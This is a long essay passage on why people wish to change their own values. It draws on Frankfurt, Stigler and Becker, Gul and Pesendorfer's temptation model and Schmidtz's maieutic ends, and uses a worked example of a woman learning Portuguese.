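# Why people want to change their own values, and whether future values can be chosen rationally

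## What it means to want different values

People's values change over a lifetime, mostly without anyone planning it. But sometimes a person wants her values to change. She might want to care more about her work, or less about what strangers think. Philosophers have discussed such wishes as part of larger questions about free will and rational choice, and psychologists as part of the study of self-control. Some economists have doubted that basic values change at all. One recurring puzzle is what a person would gain from changing her values rather than just her behavior. Another is whether she can choose her future values rationally, since she has to use her current values to make the choice.

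Ines, for example, likes to keep her evenings free (A) so she can read, cook slowly or call a friend. Her partner's family speak little besides Portuguese, and she wants to be close to them, so she has a good reason to spend some of those evenings studying the language (B). She goes to classes and learns the verbs, but she does it grudgingly, watching the clock, and finds herself wishing she cared about the language itself.

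### Values, preferences and utility

A final value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person values only for what it leads to. In *Premise one: Values are malleable*, Nora Ammann (2023) gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because he believes there are chocolates in it. When he finds out that the box is empty, he loses interest in it but still likes chocolates. Ines values Portuguese instrumentally, and would hand back the textbook if her partner's family all took up English. She values her free evenings for their own sake. People value many things in both ways at once, as most people value their health.

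Economists and decision theorists mostly work with preferences, which are comparisons between options. Ines prefers a free evening to an evening of housework if she would rather have the free evening. Suppose she can compare any two options and her comparisons are consistent, so that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. Then, at least for any finite list of options, an economist can represent her preferences with a utility function U, which assigns each option a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. The numbers represent her ranking of the options, not the pleasure she gets from them, so even someone who doesn't seek pleasure can have a utility function.

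Preference rankings also leave out reasons. Ines would rather go to her Portuguese class than stay on the sofa, and so would the man at the next desk, who loves the language and has nobody to speak it to. Their rankings of those two options are the same, but they would differ if the course were offered on condition that they never use Portuguese with another person. He would still go, and Ines would stay at home. A utility function can therefore represent the distinction between final and instrumental value, but only if it covers unusual options that separate a thing from its usual consequences.

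### Wanting to want

The standard vocabulary for describing Ines's wish comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a particular desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. When she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has what he calls a second-order volition.

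Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants to stay off it. He wants the desire to refrain to win, but it never does. Frankfurt contrasts him with a second addict, whom he calls a wanton. The wanton has the same bodily craving, may have the same conflicting desires, and may be ingenious about getting the drug, but has no view about which desire should prevail. Because the unwilling addict has taken sides, he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, even though the craving is in him. For Frankfurt, the capacity to take sides in this way is what makes someone a person. He doesn't require people to take sides thoughtfully. These second-order volitions can be capricious, and someone may form one without thinking seriously about what is at stake, so wanting to have a value is no evidence that the value is worth having.

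A person with a second-order desire wants to have a certain desire, but may not want to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. The case is different when a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt holds that this man must already want to concentrate, and he wants that desire to override his competing ones.

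Ines doesn't quite fit either description. Her desire to study already beats its rivals, since she is in class on Tuesday with her homework done, so she has no reason to envy the man who manages to concentrate on his work. But she wants something she lacks, and unlike the physician, she would be glad for it to move her. She would like to change where her desire to study comes from. In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson observes that two people can want the same thing, described in the same words, from different sources. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. At present Ines's desire to study comes entirely from her wish to be close to the family, and she would like some of it to come from the language itself.

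Watson's use of "to value" can cause confusion, because he means thinking something good or worthwhile, as opposed to merely desiring it. His example is a squash player who, while losing badly, has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but sees nothing good about doing so. Ines, by contrast, thinks her studies are well worth the time, so she already values them in Watson's sense, but she does not value Portuguese for its own sake.

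### Acting, enjoying and valuing

Wanting different values is easily confused with wanting to act differently or to enjoy different things. In a talk called *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Charlie Steiner points out that when we say a smoker wants to quit, we may mean that he would take a pill to stop him smoking, or only that he has certain feelings about quitting and talks in certain ways. Such a pill could work in different ways. One that made his hand drop whenever he reached for the packet would change what he does but leave the craving alone. One that made tobacco taste of soap would change what he enjoys. Neither would necessarily change his attachment to being a smoker, if he has one, which might come from the company he keeps while smoking or his idea of himself at nineteen.

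Ines already goes to class, so a change in how she acts can't be what she is missing. If she wanted only that, a strict timetable or a friend who drags her to class would be enough, even if she went on resenting every minute.

Ines might want to enjoy her evening Portuguese classes more. A funnier teacher or a course built around songs could help, and she would be much better off, but she still might not care about Portuguese. Suppose the family spoke Italian equally well and the same teacher taught a similar Italian class next door. If Ines would switch without regret, then she had come to value the class rather than the language. The man at the next desk, who cares about Portuguese, would feel that he was losing something by switching, even if he expected to laugh as much in the Italian class.

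People also value things for their own sake that they don't enjoy from one hour to the next. A woman who keeps up her late mother's garden through a wet November may find the digging miserable and still be appalled at the suggestion that she let it go. Enjoyment and valuing do depend on each other, though, and with some activities they can hardly be separated. Watson notes that we value eating largely because food appeals to us, and that someone who lost all appetite and took her nourishment in capsules would have lost something of worth. People may well usually come to care about a language by starting to have fun in it. If so, enjoyment would be a means to what Ines wants rather than the thing she wants.

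Ines wants to start caring about Portuguese and still love her free evenings. Ammann calls this kind of change value development, in which a person takes on a new value and keeps those she had. In value replacement, a new value replaces an old one, as when a meat-eater changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. Caring about Portuguese might still change Ines's feeling for a free evening, and she may not have thought about that.

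### New values or new information

All this assumes that what a person values for its own sake can change. Many apparent changes of this kind are changes of belief. For example, a man learns that a food he eats every day is bad for his heart, and he stops buying it. His preference about what to buy has changed, but he values his health as much as before, and perhaps the taste of the food too.

Decision theory has a tidy way of keeping the two apart. When a person is unsure what her action will lead to, the theory has her rank actions by their expected utility, which for an action a is

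$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability she assigns to each, and U(a,s) is the utility of the outcome if she does a in state s. For the man in the supermarket, the relevant states are that the food is harmful and that it is harmless. The news raises the probability that it is harmful, which lowers the expected utility of eating it without changing U. Value change, as opposed to learning, would be a change in U itself, in the utilities of the outcomes he cares about for their own sake.

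New information can also change a person's values. A climber might read that an old friend has died on a mountain and find that climbing no longer means anything to her, even though she thinks it no more dangerous than before. So the fact that someone learned something just before her preferences shifted doesn't show whether her values changed or only her beliefs.

The sceptic thinks that cases like the climber's are rare or illusory, and that people who seem to change their values have only learned something new about how to satisfy a fixed set of basic ones. This view has been close to orthodoxy in economics. The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) stated it most boldly in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they proposed that "tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next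 year and are the same for everyone.

They went straight for a hard case. The more good music a person hears, the more he tends to want, and the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had put this down to an alteration in the man's tastes. Stigler and Becker describe it differently. What the listener wants, they suggest, is music appreciation, which he has to produce for himself out of listening time and skill. Write M for appreciation and Z for everything else he consumes, so that his utility is U(M, Z). Appreciation depends on the hours he puts in, t, and on his stock of skill, S, and an extra hour yields more of it the larger S is. The stock in turn grows with past listening. So the experienced listener gets more out of an evening at a concert than the novice does, and each unit of appreciation costs him less time. With appreciation cheaper, he consumes more of it relative to other things,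 just as he would eat more cherries if the price of cherries fell. U has stayed the same throughout. (The hours he spends need not even rise, since a skilled listener can get more appreciation out of less time. Whether they do depends on how strongly his demand responds to the lower cost.)

Their explanation of heroin use relies on the same model, with the effect of past use reversed. Each dose reduces the capacity for euphoria, so it takes more of the drug to produce the same amount. A person whose demand for euphoria falls only slightly as it gets harder to produce will take more and more heroin while getting less and less from it.

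Skill, then, matters as much here as information, but the conclusion about Ines is the same. If she is reading Portuguese novels for fun in two years, Stigler and Becker would not need to say she had acquired a new value. She would have learned enough Portuguese for an hour with a novel to give her something she had always wanted.

This is partly right. "I have come to love it" often does mean "I have become good at it", and anyone who thinks her values have changed should check whether she has only become more skilled. But the argument is much weaker as a claim about every case. Stigler and Becker said that their thesis could not be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it helps to explain. Richard Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares it with its rivals using increasingly permissive models. In the most restrictive, every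 change of preference comes from new information. The next also lets a person's prior beliefs change, but not her fundamental desires. The last lets those desires change too. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, argue that the standard picture misses changes that come from experience or from psychological shifts other than learning. They treat each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the person at a given time. For example, Ines may know from her first lesson that an evening of Portuguese would be useful for Christmas with the family, tiring, and full of odd and lovely sounds. If the sounds begin to matter to her, her preferences can change though she has learned nothing new.

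Ammann considers a man called Garry who sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. A sceptic could object that perhaps Garry valued pleasure all along and has just found a new way of getting it. Ammann's main argument for genuine value change is that people have limited minds in an open-ended world. They keep meeting situations they had never conceived of, so they cannot have held values about them in advance. I doubt that this answers the objection about pleasure, because someone who only ever valued pleasure could try each new thing and see whether they enjoyed it. But it does count against the idea that a child already has all her adult values in latent form.

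A better reply is to ask whether Garry would give up poetry for good in exchange for an easier hobby guaranteed to be just as pleasant. If he would do so without regret, the sceptic was right about him. If he thinks he would be losing something, he wants more than pleasure in general. The sceptic can still say that Garry had a standing taste for the particular pleasure of poetry, even before he could read. But positing such a specific fixed taste explains very little, since it repeats the fact that needed explaining. By Stigler and Becker's own standard of usefulness, stable tastes may be the right assumption for predicting how many concert tickets people buy but not for understanding what Garry gained.

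Ines's wish doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. No fact about Portuguese or her partner's family would satisfy it, because she already believes that the course is worth her evenings. Nor does she need more willpower, because she already goes. Even if Stigler and Becker were right, and she could acquire only a stock of skill that made the novels rewarding, one could ask why she should want that now, when she is studying only to talk to the family. If studying is worth it, she can simply study, so what would caring about it add?

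## How valuing one goal makes it easier to give up another

Ines always goes to her Portuguese classes on Tuesdays. She has also set aside Thursdays to study at home with a Portuguese novel and a dictionary, but most Thursdays she cooks or rings a friend instead. Caring about the language might get her to open the novel on Thursdays. It might also make it easier to give up her free evening on Tuesdays, when she will study anyway.

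The reasoning goes like this:

1. On reflection, Ines thinks an evening of Portuguese (B) is worth more than an evening off (A).
2. Choosing B is unpleasant at the moment of choice, because just then the evening off attracts her more. This unpleasantness is the felt cost.
3. The felt cost comes back every time she faces the choice, and on some evenings it is large enough that she chooses A.
4. If she valued Portuguese itself, studying would attract her more, and passing up the evening off would hurt less.
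5. She already wants to spend her time well and would rather not suffer for it, so her present values give her a reason to want the new one.

Because of the last step, she can see the point of valuing Portuguese for its own sake without already doing so.

Parts of this argument are very old. Ericson and Laibson's *Intertemporal Choice* (2018), a survey of economic research on decisions whose good and bad effects arrive at different times, quotes Aristotle's remark that pain makes us abstain from noble acts. Nate Soares's essay *Dark Arts of Rationality* contains nearly the whole argument. Soares imagines a young woman who wants a rock star's fame and money and realizes she needs to make good music to get them. While music is only a means, she schedules her practice, cuts corners and daydreams about stardom. Once music is a goal in itself, she plays in every spare hour and her songs get better.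 She therefore has a reason to adopt the new goal, because people work harder at what they do for its own sake. Soares was thinking more about effort and inspiration than about the pain of giving something up. He has since disclaimed the essay, saying that people can get the same benefits without compromising their beliefs, but this objection applies more to its advice to cultivate false beliefs than to the musician example.

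The judgement that B is better matters because an easier sacrifice benefits only someone who is right to make it, or at least thinks she is. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, argues that people also use self-control to do things they think worse, or things they have never ranked. One of Koi's examples is Jenny, an injured professional athlete who has concluded that she ought to retire but still forces herself through painful training. Loving her sport more would make the training easier to bear, but by her own judgement that would be a bad result, because it would help to keep her in the sport.

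### A model of temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a theory in which an extra option can make a person worse off. In ordinary decision theory it can't, because the person can always ignore it. In their example, a woman decides in the morning where to have lunch. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves both and resist the hamburger. If resisting is unpleasant, she is better off at the vegetarian restaurant, even though she would eat the same meal in either place.

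The theory therefore starts from how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of options, before she has to choose from them. Gul and Pesendorfer impose four conditions on the ranking. Three are the usual ones of expected utility theory, applied to menus. The fourth is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then a menu combining the two is no better than A and no worse than B. They prove that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when some pair of functions u and v gives the worth of every menu as

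$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

Here u(x) is the considered value of an option, which is what it is worth to her when nothing else is on the menu, and v(x) is its momentary pull. At the moment of choice she takes the option with the highest total of the two. If we call that option x*, we can rewrite the formula as

$$U(A) = u(x^*) - \Big[\max_{y \in A} v(y) - v(x^*)\Big].$$

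The part in square brackets is the felt cost, which is the pull of the most tempting option on the menu minus the pull of the option she chose. If she chooses the most tempting option, the felt cost is zero.

Suppose that on a Thursday the evening off has u(off) = 4 and v(off) = 9, and studying has u(study) = 10 and v(study) = 1. The evening off totals 13 and studying totals 11, so she takes the evening off. The menu is worth 13 − 9 = 4, the same as if studying had never been possible. If she forced herself to study, she would get 10, but the discomfort of resisting the evening off would take away 9 − 1 = 8, leaving her with 2. Given how strongly the evening off attracts her, she does better to give in, and telling her that Portuguese is important wouldn't change her choice.

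The units are arbitrary, since doubling every u and every v, or adding a constant to all the v's, would describe the same person. But the comparisons are meaningful. A felt cost of 8 is too much for Ines because studying is only 6 better than the evening off.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, u and v stay fixed. To model a change in values, we have to go beyond it and compare two versions of Ines who agree about considered value but differ in what attracts them. Suppose that coming to care about Portuguese raises v(study) from 1 to 7. The total for studying is now 17, against 13 for the evening off, so she studies. The felt cost is 9 − 7 = 2, and the menu is worth 8. Her judgement of what the two evenings are worth hasn't moved, and by that judgement she has gone from 4 to 8. Here is the same Thursday for other strengths of pull:

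| v(study) | What she does | Felt cost | Worth of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the evening off | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | either | 0 if off, 6 if she studies | 4 |
| 5 | studies | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | studies | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | studies | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | studies | 0 | 10 |

Her choice changes once v(study) passes 3, because 10 + v(study) then exceeds 13. Up to that point, warming to the language gains her nothing. From 3 to 9, each extra unit of pull adds one unit of worth, and past 9 there is no felt cost left to remove.

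If the pull toward Portuguese becomes too strong, it can make other evenings worse. Suppose a friend in trouble asks for company one Thursday, and Ines is choosing only between visiting her (u = 12, v = 6) and studying. With the original pull of 1 toward Portuguese, Ines visits with no felt cost, and the evening is worth 12. With a pull of 7, she still visits, but with a felt cost of 1. With a pull of 10, she would stay home and study, and the evening would be worth 10.

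Gul and Pesendorfer treat people who can't resist temptation at all as a limiting case. Such people choose whatever attracts them most and use considered value only to break ties. If Ines were like this, a pull of 7 towards studying wouldn't help her. She would keep taking Thursdays off until the pull of studying reached 9, the same as that of the evening off.

### When only her judgement changes

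So far, only what attracts Ines has changed. She might instead come to value Portuguese more by becoming more convinced that studying is worthwhile. Let u(study) rise from 10 to 14 and leave v(study) at 1. The total for studying is now 15, more than the 13 for cooking, so she studies. But she still feels a loss of 8 from giving up cooking. By her old values, an evening of study is worth 10, so she ends up with 2, which is worse than the 4 she had when she cooked.

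By her new values, Ines gets 14 − 8 = 6, and she may well be glad of the change. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who give weight to both their current outlook and the one they expect to have. If Ines weighted the two equally, the change would be worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4 to her, the same as she gets now by taking the evening off. But the five-step argument was supposed to work with her present values alone, and by those she would reject the change.

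This is a practical worry too, because thinking hard about the reasons to study may well lead Ines to judge it more valuable without feeling any more drawn to it. In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, the social psychologists DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017) discuss people who want attitudes they don't have, such as a student who wants to enjoy studying more. They suggest that facts may change which attitude a person wants without changing the one she has. A man who loves chocolate cake may learn how bad it is for him and wish he liked it less, but still like it just as much. Something similar might happen to Ines if she reads an article about the benefits of bilingualism.

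The account therefore depends on the claim that valuing something makes it more attractive at the moment of choice, which isn't always true. If the woman with her late mother's garden came to value it even more, she might become more determined to go out and dig but dread a wet morning as much as before.

The converse problem is that if Ines only needs a stronger pull toward studying, she could get it without valuing anything new. A plate of good cheese next to the novel might raise v(study) to 7, and the formula would give the same answer. Making the evening off less attractive, by lowering v(off) from 9 to 3, would also bring the menu's value to 8, though coming to care less about her free evenings has its own dangers.

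Caring about Portuguese might help Ines in more situations than the cheese would. It could help on the train, during a long chapter on the subjunctive, or at lunch with her partner's uncles when she is tired and everyone is talking at once. That seems a good reason to prefer it, but it depends on what caring is usually like and how many situations she expects to face, so we can't derive it from the formula for a single evening.

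### When she would study anyway

On Tuesdays the class is already paid for and the others are expecting her, so the evening off attracts her less. Let v(off) be 5, with the other numbers as they were at the start. Studying then totals 11 and the evening off 9, so she goes to class. The felt cost is 5 − 1 = 4, and the menu is worth 6. If v(study) rises from 1 to 4, she still goes to class, but the felt cost drops to 1 and the menu is worth 9.

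Ericson and Laibson call cases like her Thursdays strong temptation and cases like her Tuesdays weak temptation. Their example is someone choosing between exercise and a nap. Under strong temptation, she naps either way, so having both options is no better than having only the nap. Under weak temptation, she exercises but would have been happier without the option to nap.

This partly answers the objection that if studying is worth it, Ines can simply study. She already studies on Tuesdays, but she loses 4 in value each time. After the change, her behavior would look the same to an observer, except perhaps that she would look at the clock less.

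The opposite argument would apply to some people. Ericson and Laibson mention in a footnote that someone might take pride in resisting temptation, and so prefer refusing an available nap to never having the choice. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't describe such a person, because in it resisting temptation can be unpleasant or neutral but never pleasant. If Ines walked to class on Tuesdays feeling pleased with herself for leaving the sofa, coming to love Portuguese would take that pleasure away. She might still want to love it, but for some other reason.

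### Removing the temptation instead

If the trouble is that the evening off is tempting, Ines could precommit, removing the temptation and leaving her values as they are. Suppose she arranges to spend every Thursday with her partner's grandmother, who speaks only Portuguese and won't let her leave early. Her menu then has only one option, so she has nothing to resist and the evening is worth u(study) = 10. That is better than the 8 she gets by raising v(study) to 7. No change in what attracts her could make this menu worth more than 10, because its worth is always the considered value of what she chooses minus a felt cost that is never below zero. So if precommitment had no drawbacks and were always available, the account would give her no reason to change her values for the sake of her Thursdays.

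But precommitment usually has drawbacks. The grandmother lives across town, and Ines will have to go even when she has a cold or a friend needs her. Changing her values has drawbacks too, though they may come mostly at the beginning, in the months she spends looking for Portuguese authors she might like and abandoning most of them. The change brings her 4 more each Thursday, or 200 over fifty Thursdays. If she loses 100 at the start, she still gains 100 overall, provided the attempt works. If it might fail, and she loses the 100 either way, it needs a better than even chance of success to be worth trying. She needs 25 Thursdays to make up the initial loss, so the change wouldn't be worth making if she expected to stop studying by the spring.

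Precommitment gains her 6 each Thursday, minus the burden of arranging it. With the same numbers, it is better than changing her values as long as that burden is under 4 a week. If getting across town and losing the freedom to cancel are a bigger burden than that, she does better by learning to care.

The comparison also depends on how many situations the new value covers. If v(study) is 7 on Tuesdays as well, Portuguese attracts her more than the evening off does on those days, and the felt cost of 4 disappears. Over fifty Tuesdays, she avoids another 200 of felt cost with the same initial effort. The grandmother can only help with Thursdays. Gul and Pesendorfer have a related general result. The closer a person's considered values are to her momentary pulls, in a sense they define precisely, the fewer menus she would want to cut down in advance, and so the less use she has for precommitment.

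Economists have other models in which people give something up to change their own preferences. In one that Ericson and Laibson describe, due to Fudenberg and Levine, a far-sighted self makes a sacrifice to influence the preferences of a short-sighted self, which then makes the choice. The influence lasts only for the present occasion, so Ines would have to talk herself round again every Thursday. The economist Matthew Nagler's *Thoughts matter* (2022) is closer to what she has in mind. In his model, a person makes a mental effort to adjust to what she has chosen, and this lasting adjustment adds to what she later gets from the choice. Nagler's consumer foresees these benefits correctly, but he notes evidence that real people may not, in which case they would sometimes fail to make changes that would have left them better off.

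People rarely pay for precommitment, and Ericson and Laibson list the reason among the open questions in their field. If people don't pay because they find temptation easy to resist, changing their values would also do little for them. If they don't foresee the temptation, they will have no more reason to work on their values than to precommit. But if they dislike precommitment because it is inflexible, a change of values could still appeal to them, since it would leave Ines, for example, free to visit her friend.

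### Impatience as another explanation

Many economists would describe Ines's Thursdays differently. They would say that she gives too much weight to the present, and that the sofa wins because its pleasures come now. The usual model of this is called present bias. Let f_t be how pleasant or unpleasant things are for her in period t. Then at time t she ranks her options by

$$f_t + \beta\,(\delta f_{t+1} + \delta^2 f_{t+2} + \cdots),$$

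where δ is ordinary patience and β, a number below 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now. Take δ = 1 and β = ½. Suppose an evening's study is 6 less pleasant than an evening off and brings benefits of 10 later. Tonight, studying comes to −6 + ½ × 10 = −1, so she doesn't do it. Seen from tonight, though, studying next Thursday comes to ½ × (−6 + 10) = 2, so she sincerely plans to do it then. Next Thursday she is back at −1.

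In this model, coming to care about Portuguese could help Ines by making study less tedious. If the unpleasantness fell from 6 to 4, tonight's figure would be +1 and she would open the novel. She could also try to become more patient, which would raise β. Becker and Mulligan model this kind of effort to discount the future less in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997). But greater patience would also get Ines to floss and save for retirement, and she could have it without caring about Portuguese, so wanting more patience doesn't explain why she wants to love this language in particular.

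It would be hard to tell the two models apart just by watching her Thursdays. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer report that, in finite settings, their model can reproduce all the behavior that present-bias models generate. (Nor does choosing their model mean believing in an undivided self. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, show that the same formula can describe a costly conflict between a planner and a doer inside one person.)

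Tuesdays are more informative. A present-biased person will pay to have an option removed only if that changes what she does. In the temptation model, Ines would pay up to 4 to have her free evening taken away on a Tuesday, even though she is going to class regardless. If she wouldn't pay anything, the sacrifice may not bother her, and she might just find the classes dull. Caring about the language could still make them less dull, but that benefit would be unrelated to the evening she was giving up. Experiments can test whether people will pay to remove an option they wouldn't choose anyway.

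### Other reasons for wanting a new value

Even if the temptation model describes Ines correctly, her wish to care about Portuguese may come from somewhere else. She might want approval from her partner's mother, who would be touched to see her reading a Portuguese novel for pleasure. If so, the wish should weaken when nobody could ever find out how she felt, and seeming to love the language should do almost as well as loving it. Neither should be true if she wants the sacrifice to be easier, since pretending to love Portuguese wouldn't make the sacrifice feel any smaller.

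DeMarree and colleagues distinguish between the attitude a person would ideally like to have and the one she feels she ought to have, which they suggest may owe more to other people's expectations. When they asked students about McDonald's, those with more favorable ideal attitudes thought they were more likely to eat there, even after accounting for their actual attitudes. After accounting for both actual and ideal attitudes, students with more favorable "ought" attitudes thought they were less likely to eat there. This is tentative evidence, because the result was unexpected, it concerns only one fast-food chain, and the team's earlier work had found that the two kinds of attitude had similar effects. But it is a reason to ask Ines which kind she has.

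Her wish may instead be a moral one, if she thinks that someone joining a family should give its language more than dutiful attention. We would then expect her to still want to care on Thursdays at the grandmother's, where she has no evening off to resist and no sense of sacrifice to reduce. On the temptation account, we would expect the wish to fade there, unless she is thinking about her Tuesdays.

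Moral wishes also show that the account only partly explains why people want to change what they want. A comfortable man may want to care more about suffering in distant countries, knowing that he will enjoy his comforts less if he does. If he gives little now and isn't bothered by it, he has no painful sacrifice to make easier, and caring more would give him one. Frankfurt's physician, who wants to feel a craving so that he can understand his patients, isn't trying to make a sacrifice easier either.

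The last possibility is that Ines wants her life so far to make sense. She has spent many evenings on Portuguese, and that would have been time well spent for someone who loved it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) describes how people act first, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopt them.

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) turns this into a model with testable predictions. In its main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and on the day there is a snowstorm. The game is worth 180 to him and the drive through the snow costs him 200, so he should stay at home, but then he would have to admit that buying the ticket turned out to be a mistake. If he goes, and persuades himself that he loves basketball enough to make the game worth 300, then both buying the ticket and going look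 right.

In the model, Bob maximizes a weighted average of his real utility, with weight 1 − γ, and a penalty, with weight γ. His real utility is −100 if he stays at home and −120 if he goes. The penalty is the amount by which everything he did falls short of the best he could have done, judged by whatever enthusiasm for basketball he adopts. That shortfall is at least 100 if he stays at home and can be zero if he goes. Staying therefore gives him −100 at best, while going can give him −120(1 − γ), so he goes if γ is more than one sixth. If the ticket had been free, he would have made no mistake, and he would stay at home and like basketball as much as he ordinarily does.

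The model describes preferences that shift, whereas Ines so far only wishes that hers would. Still, it suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. Suppose she pays for a year of Portuguese classes and then her partner's family all take up English. By her own standards, the classes were a waste. If her motive is to justify the past, she should now start to find Portuguese beautiful. But if she wants to make a worthwhile sacrifice easier, her wish should disappear, because the sacrifice is no longer worthwhile.

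If the family goes on speaking Portuguese, the classes were not a mistake, so under Eyster and colleagues' model her preferences should not change. Timing would also be a clue. A wish to justify the past should grow with the number of evenings she has already spent, whereas a wish for easier Tuesdays should be strongest in September, when nearly all of them are still to come.

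## Valuing something for its own sake because it is useful to

If Ines's whole family started speaking English, she would no longer have a reason to want to care about Portuguese. But if she already cared about it, would she stop caring?

The answer depends partly on what kind of value she would have acquired. Her reasons for wanting to care about Portuguese are instrumental, since she wants her Tuesdays to hurt less and wants to open the novel on Thursdays. One might naturally suspect that a value adopted for such reasons must stay instrumental, and that she would still be studying the language for the sake of something else, however warmly she came to talk about it.

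### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) argues that a person's reasons for adopting an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. He uses "end" to mean anything a person actually pursues, whether or not she ought to. Besides final and instrumental ends, he recognizes constitutive ends. For example, if someone runs two miles because he wants aerobic exercise, the run is itself the exercise rather than a means to it.

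Schmidtz then adds his own kind of end, the maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The name comes from the word for midwifery. For example, Kate, a teenager, has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She can achieve this only by adopting a more particular goal. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and in time pursues surgery for its own sake. The goal of finding someone to love is also a maieutic end.

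An obvious objection is that if Kate took up medicine in order to have a career, then medicine is her means to having one. Schmidtz answers by comparing her with a Kate who wants only prestige. That Kate would lose her reasons for being a surgeon if she stopped caring about prestige. The first Kate no longer has the goal of settling on a career, because she has achieved it, but she still has her reasons to operate. She may still be glad to have a career, but she doesn't need to pursue one unless she is at risk of losing hers.

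Schmidtz also mentions that he may have nurtured his love of writing partly because he knew that academics who love to write do well, but he finds it implausible that he must therefore lose all desire to write when he retires. He seems to be right, because how someone came by a value doesn't settle what kind of value it is. A man might join a choir to get out of the house on Mondays and ten years later be singing for the sake of the music.

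But Kate's original wish disappears once she has a career, whereas Ines will keep wanting easier Tuesdays. Schmidtz mentions a closer parallel to Ines's case. A person might be healthier if he ate broccoli for the taste rather than for his health, so he has an instrumental reason to want to like it, but that reason lasts only as long as he cares about being healthy. Schmidtz sets this example aside because he is looking for final ends whose justification doesn't depend on some further end that persists. Similarly, Ines could rationally choose to value Portuguese for its own sake, but her reason for choosing to do so would last only as long as she wanted to be close to the family.

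She might also have a maieutic end, if she felt she had too few things to care about. But beekeeping might serve that end as well as Portuguese, and she seems to want to love Portuguese in particular.

Schmidtz hopes to go further and show that all of a person's ends could be justified, with none simply given. Choosing a career or a spouse serves the more general end of finding something to live for. In the first version of his model, people simply have that end. In the second, it is justified because having something to live for strengthens people's will to live and so helps them survive, but survival is still an end they simply have. In the third, survival is justified too. Once Kate has her patients and her husband, she has to stay alive to look after them. The justifications now form a circle that leaves no end unjustified, and Schmidtz thinks that justifying every end in the circle justifies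 the whole.

But a family feud could complete the circle just as well, since it gives a man a reason to live and he has to stay alive to carry it on. Schmidtz claims only that a person can be rational in choosing a final end, which leaves open whether the end itself has any merit. He does suggest comparing ends by whether they make a person feel she is doing something important, suit her talents and are hard enough to keep her busy. Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find it intolerable, so it will never give her what surgery does. He adds that even a perfectly satisfied chess grandmaster may have chosen badly, if devotion to chess has left him barely able to care about anything else. Ines could make the same mistake with Portuguese, and her happiness could keep her from noticing it.

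### Why final values can be useful

People benefit from having final ends, apart from what they gain by achieving them, as Frankfurt argues in *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000). Calling a final end useful can sound odd, because usefulness belongs to means on the familiar picture he describes in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (2009). On his account, someone with no final ends has nothing worthwhile to do and would be dreadfully bored. He takes boredom more seriously than most people do, because he thinks that as it deepens, her attention slackens, she stops noticing differences between things, and at the extreme she stops being conscious of anything.

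Final ends are therefore useful, but only to someone who values them for themselves. Someone who pursued an aim only to relieve boredom would be treating it as a means, and would still lack a final end. Frankfurt thinks love works the same way. Suppose a man tells a woman that loving her is the only thing that makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she probably won't think he is using her to make himself feel better. He benefits from loving her only if he cares about her for her own sake, so his self-interest doesn't conflict with his selflessness.

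Ines is in a similar position, since reminding herself how convenient it would be to love Portuguese won't make a free evening easier to give up. The connection is looser in her case, though. Frankfurt's lover can't have the benefit without the love, because the benefit consists in loving someone. Ines could get some of hers from a plate of cheese beside the novel. So his argument gives her good reason to think that a useful value can be a wholehearted one, but it doesn't show that she needs one. (He also thinks that people can't love things just by choosing to, which is a separate difficulty.)

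### Caring on a condition

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that it spoils his game. A professional tells him to think less about his performance and devote himself to the play. He works at this for some time, finds it unexpectedly satisfying, and plays better. Without these results, he would have given up the attempt. He doesn't hide from himself that he wants to win, but if he caught himself thinking that winning was all he cared about, he would take it as a sign that his old, unhelpful attitude was coming back.

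Railton uses him to introduce a more ambitious character, the sophisticated hedonist, who wants the happiest life he can get. He notices that happy people don't spend their days working out what will make them happy. For example, they are loyal to their friends, and merely seeming loyal wouldn't have made them happy, so he sets out to become a loyal friend. If he succeeds, he will do many things purely for his friends' sake. But he wouldn't live this way if another life open to him would be happier.

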